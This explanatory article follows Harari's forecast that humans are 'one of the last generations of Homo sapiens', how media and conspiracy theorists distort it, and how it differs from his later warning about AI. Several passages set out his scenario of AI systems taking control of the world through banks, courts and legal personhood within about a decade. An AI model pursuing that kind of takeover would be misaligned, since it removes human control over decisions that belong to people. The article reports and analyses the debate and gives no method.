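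Harari says in *Homo Deus* that predictions for 2100 or 2200 are a waste of time. He means that we can't foresee what beings with different minds would do, so he can consistently predict that such beings will arrive. But he breaks his own rule when he says how different from us they will be.

Narayanan points to another passage in *Homo Deus*, where Harari wrote that the era in which humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics was "probably over". Covid-19 arrived about three years after the English edition and had officially killed more than 6 million people by the time she wrote. Narayanan says Harari could not have been more wrong. That is a bit harsh, since scientists had vaccines within a year and "helpless" is a strong word. But like his forecast that Homo sapiens will disappear, the prediction was a hedged extrapolation from technical progress, and it did badly within a few years.

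Klepp thinks futurist writing has a poor record. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) imagined the year 2000 without wars, banks or lawyers. More than 200 futurist tracts and novels appeared in English over the next 25 years, and Klepp says all of them were wrong. That should lower confidence in a detailed picture of 2200, although Harari's claim is much less detailed than Bellamy's.

Harari hasn't said what would change his mind, though he has made a more specific prediction about the near future. In New York he said that within five to ten years it would probably be possible to connect a Kindle to sensors that track a reader's blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone can check that in 2027. Nobody alive today will be able to check the longer forecast in full, but some observations would count against it well before the deadline. One would be repeated failure to change complex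 mental traits by editing many genes. Another would be if brain implants were still medical devices for the paralysed in 2080 and few healthy people wanted one. If most parents were still having babies without editing their genes in 2130, and adults were still choosing not to alter their own minds, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

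## How the line is quoted in debates about AI

The forecast probably reached its biggest audience in October 2021, when Anderson Cooper read it back to Harari on the American television programme *60 Minutes*. In the CBS News transcript, Cooper quotes him as saying, "We are one of the last generations of Homo sapiens," and predicting that within a century or two, entities that differ from us more than we differ from chimpanzees will dominate the Earth. Harari answered, "Yeah." Cooper said it had freaked him out and asked what it meant.

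Cooper's version is close to what Harari said in Santa Barbara in 2017, but it leaves out "probably" and the Neanderthals. The programme also showed a clip of the 2018 Davos talk, so the line may come from there. Leaving out the Neanderthals doesn't change the claim, since anything further from us than a chimpanzee is also further from us than a Neanderthal. But without "probably", the line presents a likely event as certain. Harari didn't put the word back, but his "Yeah" is weak evidence that he had become certain, since he may only have been confirming that the words were his.

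Harari was more careful in his explanation, saying only that we would soon "have the power to re-engineer our bodies and brains", not that we would use it. He named the same three routes as in *Homo Deus*: genetic engineering, direct links between brains and computers, and the creation of "completely non-organic entities", such as artificial intelligence. When Cooper suggested that this would create another species, Harari said it was "way beyond just another species".

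Later in the interview, Harari described a different danger, that computers would solve more and more problems better than we do without feeling anything. When Cooper asked whether computers would have power over us, Harari said, "They are already gaining power over us." Viewers could easily have taken the forecast and this early version of his later warning about AI for a single prediction, since they heard both in one programme.

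### What changes in the retelling

CBS News' *60 Minutes sits down with historian and author Yuval Noah Harari*, a companion article to the broadcast, misattributes the line by presenting Cooper's wording as part of the premise of *Sapiens*. The idea is in the book's last chapter, but the wording comes from the talks. The article also reports Harari as saying that different human species have lived alongside one another before, which fits his caste scenario better than it fits the forecast.

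*'That freaked me out'*, a report on the interview by the American news site Raw Story, has "the last generation" in quotation marks in its headline, although the article itself correctly has "one of the last generations". The correct wording allows for several more generations, whereas "the last generation" would mean that no Homo sapiens would be born after us and the species would be gone in about a century.

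The forecast also appears in writing about risks to human survival. *Yuval Noah Harari on The Future of Humanity*, a blog post from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that works on such risks, keeps "probably" but shortens the time to "within a century". It describes the new rulers as intelligent species that are "barely biological". It mentions upgrading humans only later, after a warning about an AI arms race, as another thing the technology will let us do. A reader would not learn from the post that Harari expected people to turn themselves into the beings that replace them.

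A review in ACM Ubiquity begins with the fear that intelligent machines will eliminate us, as in the *Terminator* films, and mentions the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. It then offers the alternative view of Harari, who expects our extinction "by human choice, not machine intelligence".

This is much closer to what Harari meant, although the reviewer's timeframe of a century is too short for the later talks. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because intelligent machines are one of Harari's three routes, as the reviewer explains further down, and Harari expects the three to blend.

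### From a warning to a plot

The worst distortions come from conspiracy theories about the World Economic Forum, though most of those that fact-checkers have documented start from other remarks by Harari. On 22 October 2022 the website NewsPunch accused the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, of planning a "mass extinction event". Malashenko (2022), in *Fact Check*, traced the supposedly leaked video to two public interviews, one of which was Harari's conversation that August on the podcast *The TED Interview*.

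Harari made the remark in an interview, while explaining what he thought had happened to liberalism. He said that every 20th-century government, democratic or not, needed millions of workers and soldiers to build its future, but that now "we just don't need the vast majority of the population". The Journal, an Irish news site, found the same words on an image that Facebook users had shared hundreds of times. One user wrote that Harari was "devoted to slaying future generations". The remark sounds brutal on its own, but Harari was not planning to get rid of people. In the interview he described the prospect of most people being unneeded as dystopian, and suggested that societies might avoid it by paying people to raise children and build communities.

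In another case, NewsPunch drew on *Homo Deus*. Haag and Ross, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, found that it had confused statements from the book with the policy of the World Economic Forum, which it claimed would turn humans into gods. The video version had 758,000 views. Kulkarni (2023), at the same site, found people sharing one of Harari's speeches on the dangers of AI as if he were announcing a plan to control humans.

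Harari doesn't work for the Forum. AAP FactCheck's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* cites a spokesman who told USA Today that Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee. He does speak at its meetings, most recently in the session published as the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Besides changing his wording, the conspiracy theorists described things that he fears, or thinks likely, as things that powerful people have decided to do.

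### How Harari's own emphasis moved

Harari has made the forecast harder to quote because he now talks mostly about something else. In November 2016 he told the Spanish newspaper El País that an elite would use technology to pull away from the masses and become a new species (republished in Portuguese by IHU, 2016). When he spoke to the same paper in Lisbon in July 2026, he explained that AI is an agent, not a tool (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). He said a knife can't decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, but an AI weapon could choose which building to hit and could invent another weapon.

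The change was clear by 2023, when Harari wrote an essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. He wrote that people had until then feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means. He thought the new danger to civilisation came from machines that had learned to use language.

That September, Harari spoke at the CogX Festival in London. *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reported the talk for Fortune under a headline that AI "could wipe us out". Harari's quoted words are mostly weaker than that. He compared AI to an alien species that might be nice and might cure cancer, but would "take our power to control the world from us". By "the end of human history" he meant the end of the period in which humans dominate. He also raised the possibility of extinction, saying, "Maybe we don't survive it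 this time," but he gave a timeframe only for the loss of control. He said humans would stay in control for "five, 10, 30" years, and that he didn't know which.

In *Yuval Noah Harari*, a January 2024 El País interview, Harari still expected the technological revolution to improve the health of healthy people as well as cure the sick. Hours later, he told an audience in Madrid that without regulation soon, "we will lose control of our lives".

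By 2026 Harari had a fairly detailed account of how humans would lose control. In a talk called *The next 50 years* he said that "AI bureaucrats" might take over the world, but killer robots would not. Humans run the planet through banks, courts, churches and companies, which all depend on language, and he thinks AI will soon handle language better than we do.

He worries most about governments granting AI systems legal personhood. He said Argentina had just announced that it would do this. Most legal systems already treat a company as a person that can hold a bank account, sue and give money to politicians. He thinks this has been harmless so far because humans always made the company's decisions. If AI systems become legal persons, a company could employ people and take them to court with no human in charge. When asked which decision humanity could not take back, he named granting AI systems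 legal personhood.

*Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in the Slovenian weekly *Mladina*, has a similar message: people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

None of this requires humans to upgrade themselves. In *The next 50 years*, Harari comes closest to his old forecast when he speculates that language may be freeing itself from the apes who made it and may spread through the universe "without us".

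### The reported date of 2028

In August 2026 Harari gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, who had recently interviewed Musk. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the conversation, says he agreed with Musk that if present trends continue, AI will quite likely outsmart us within ten years and take control as a result. He rejected the idea that this is inevitable. In his view, that idea excuses the heads of AI companies from responsibility.

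Some coverage gives a much earlier date. According to the summary at the top of ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, humanity may lose control of AI as early as 2028. But in the interview itself, Harari puts the takeover ten years away, and only if the AI race continues. The headline of *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), from the Chilean news site El Mostrador, quotes him as saying only that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds".

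*尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), published on the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, supports the weaker reading. In it, Harari urges American voters to question politicians about AI before the midterm elections, because we may have crossed thresholds by 2028 and by 2036 it will almost certainly be too late. So 2028 looks more like a deadline for acting than a date for losing control. The Russian summary shortened his timescale, much as Raw Story's headline did with the older line.

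In October, the journalist Maria Ressa asked Harari on stage in London how much time was left, and The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records his answer as "Nobody has any idea." He said humans were still in control and could stay in control if they made the right decisions, including not racing to superintelligence. If they made the wrong ones, he said, something else would control the world "within a very short time".

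He also told Ressa that a less intelligent entity has never controlled a more intelligent one. That is too strong, since people often work for less intelligent bosses, but he was thinking of a gap like the one between humans and chickens.

Harari's latest long conversation on the subject was in November with Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) introduces it as a discussion of whether vastly greater intelligence will help us understand ourselves or make the world harder to understand.

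It is unclear whether Harari still expects an upgrade within a century or two. His warnings about AI are consistent with either possibility.

### Why the old line doesn't fit the new warning

Harari's memorable sentence about the end of Homo sapiens and his recent warning about AI are different claims, though it's tempting for people writing about AI risk to combine them.

| | The forecast, as he put it in New York in 2017 | The warning, as he put it in August 2026 |
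|---|---|---|
| What happens | Homo sapiens disappears | Humans no longer run the world |
| Cause | People upgrade themselves | People hand decisions to AI, which takes over |
| When | Within a century or two | In about ten years, if the race continues |
| Confidence | "Very likely" | Quite likely on present trends, but avoidable |

If a writer uses "one of the last generations" to illustrate the warning, readers will probably combine the disappearance in the quote with the ten years in the warning and conclude that AI will wipe us out by 2036, which is far more extreme than either claim. In the Economist interview, Harari made a grim comparison that doesn't involve extinction. He likened people who cannot follow an AI-run financial system to cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they can't understand.

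The evidence for the two claims also differs. If embryo editing proved unworkable, for example, that would weaken the forecast but not the warning.

Similar phrases make the confusion worse. Žižek (2026), in *HARARI’S 2030s*, discusses a talk in which Harari describes the world of 2030, and takes its premise to be "the end of humanity as we knew it". Žižek is writing about language that no longer depends on human speakers, which could happen without any change in human bodies. But Harari had predicted in New York the end of Homo sapiens "as we have known it", so a reader could easily think that he had brought the same event forward by a century or more.

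Harari's 200-year timeline for the effects of AI can also be confused with the outer limit of his forecast. *'Sapiens' author warns AI's real timeline is 200 years*, a news report from Davos in January 2026, quotes him as saying that when he talks about the long term, "I think 200 years". He was talking about how long the social and political consequences of AI might take to emerge, as those of the Industrial Revolution did.

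The two claims are connected, but the connection doesn't justify merging them. In the Economist interview, Harari accused Musk of contradicting himself by expecting AI to take over in ten years while worrying about a civil war in Britain in twenty. Harari asked why, if AI is going to run the planet, anyone should worry about things that will no longer matter. The same objection applies to his own forecast. If AI is in charge by 2036, humans may not get to decide whether to upgrade anybody in 2126. AI might still change us or let us die out, but then Homo sapiens would not have disappeared by its own choice.
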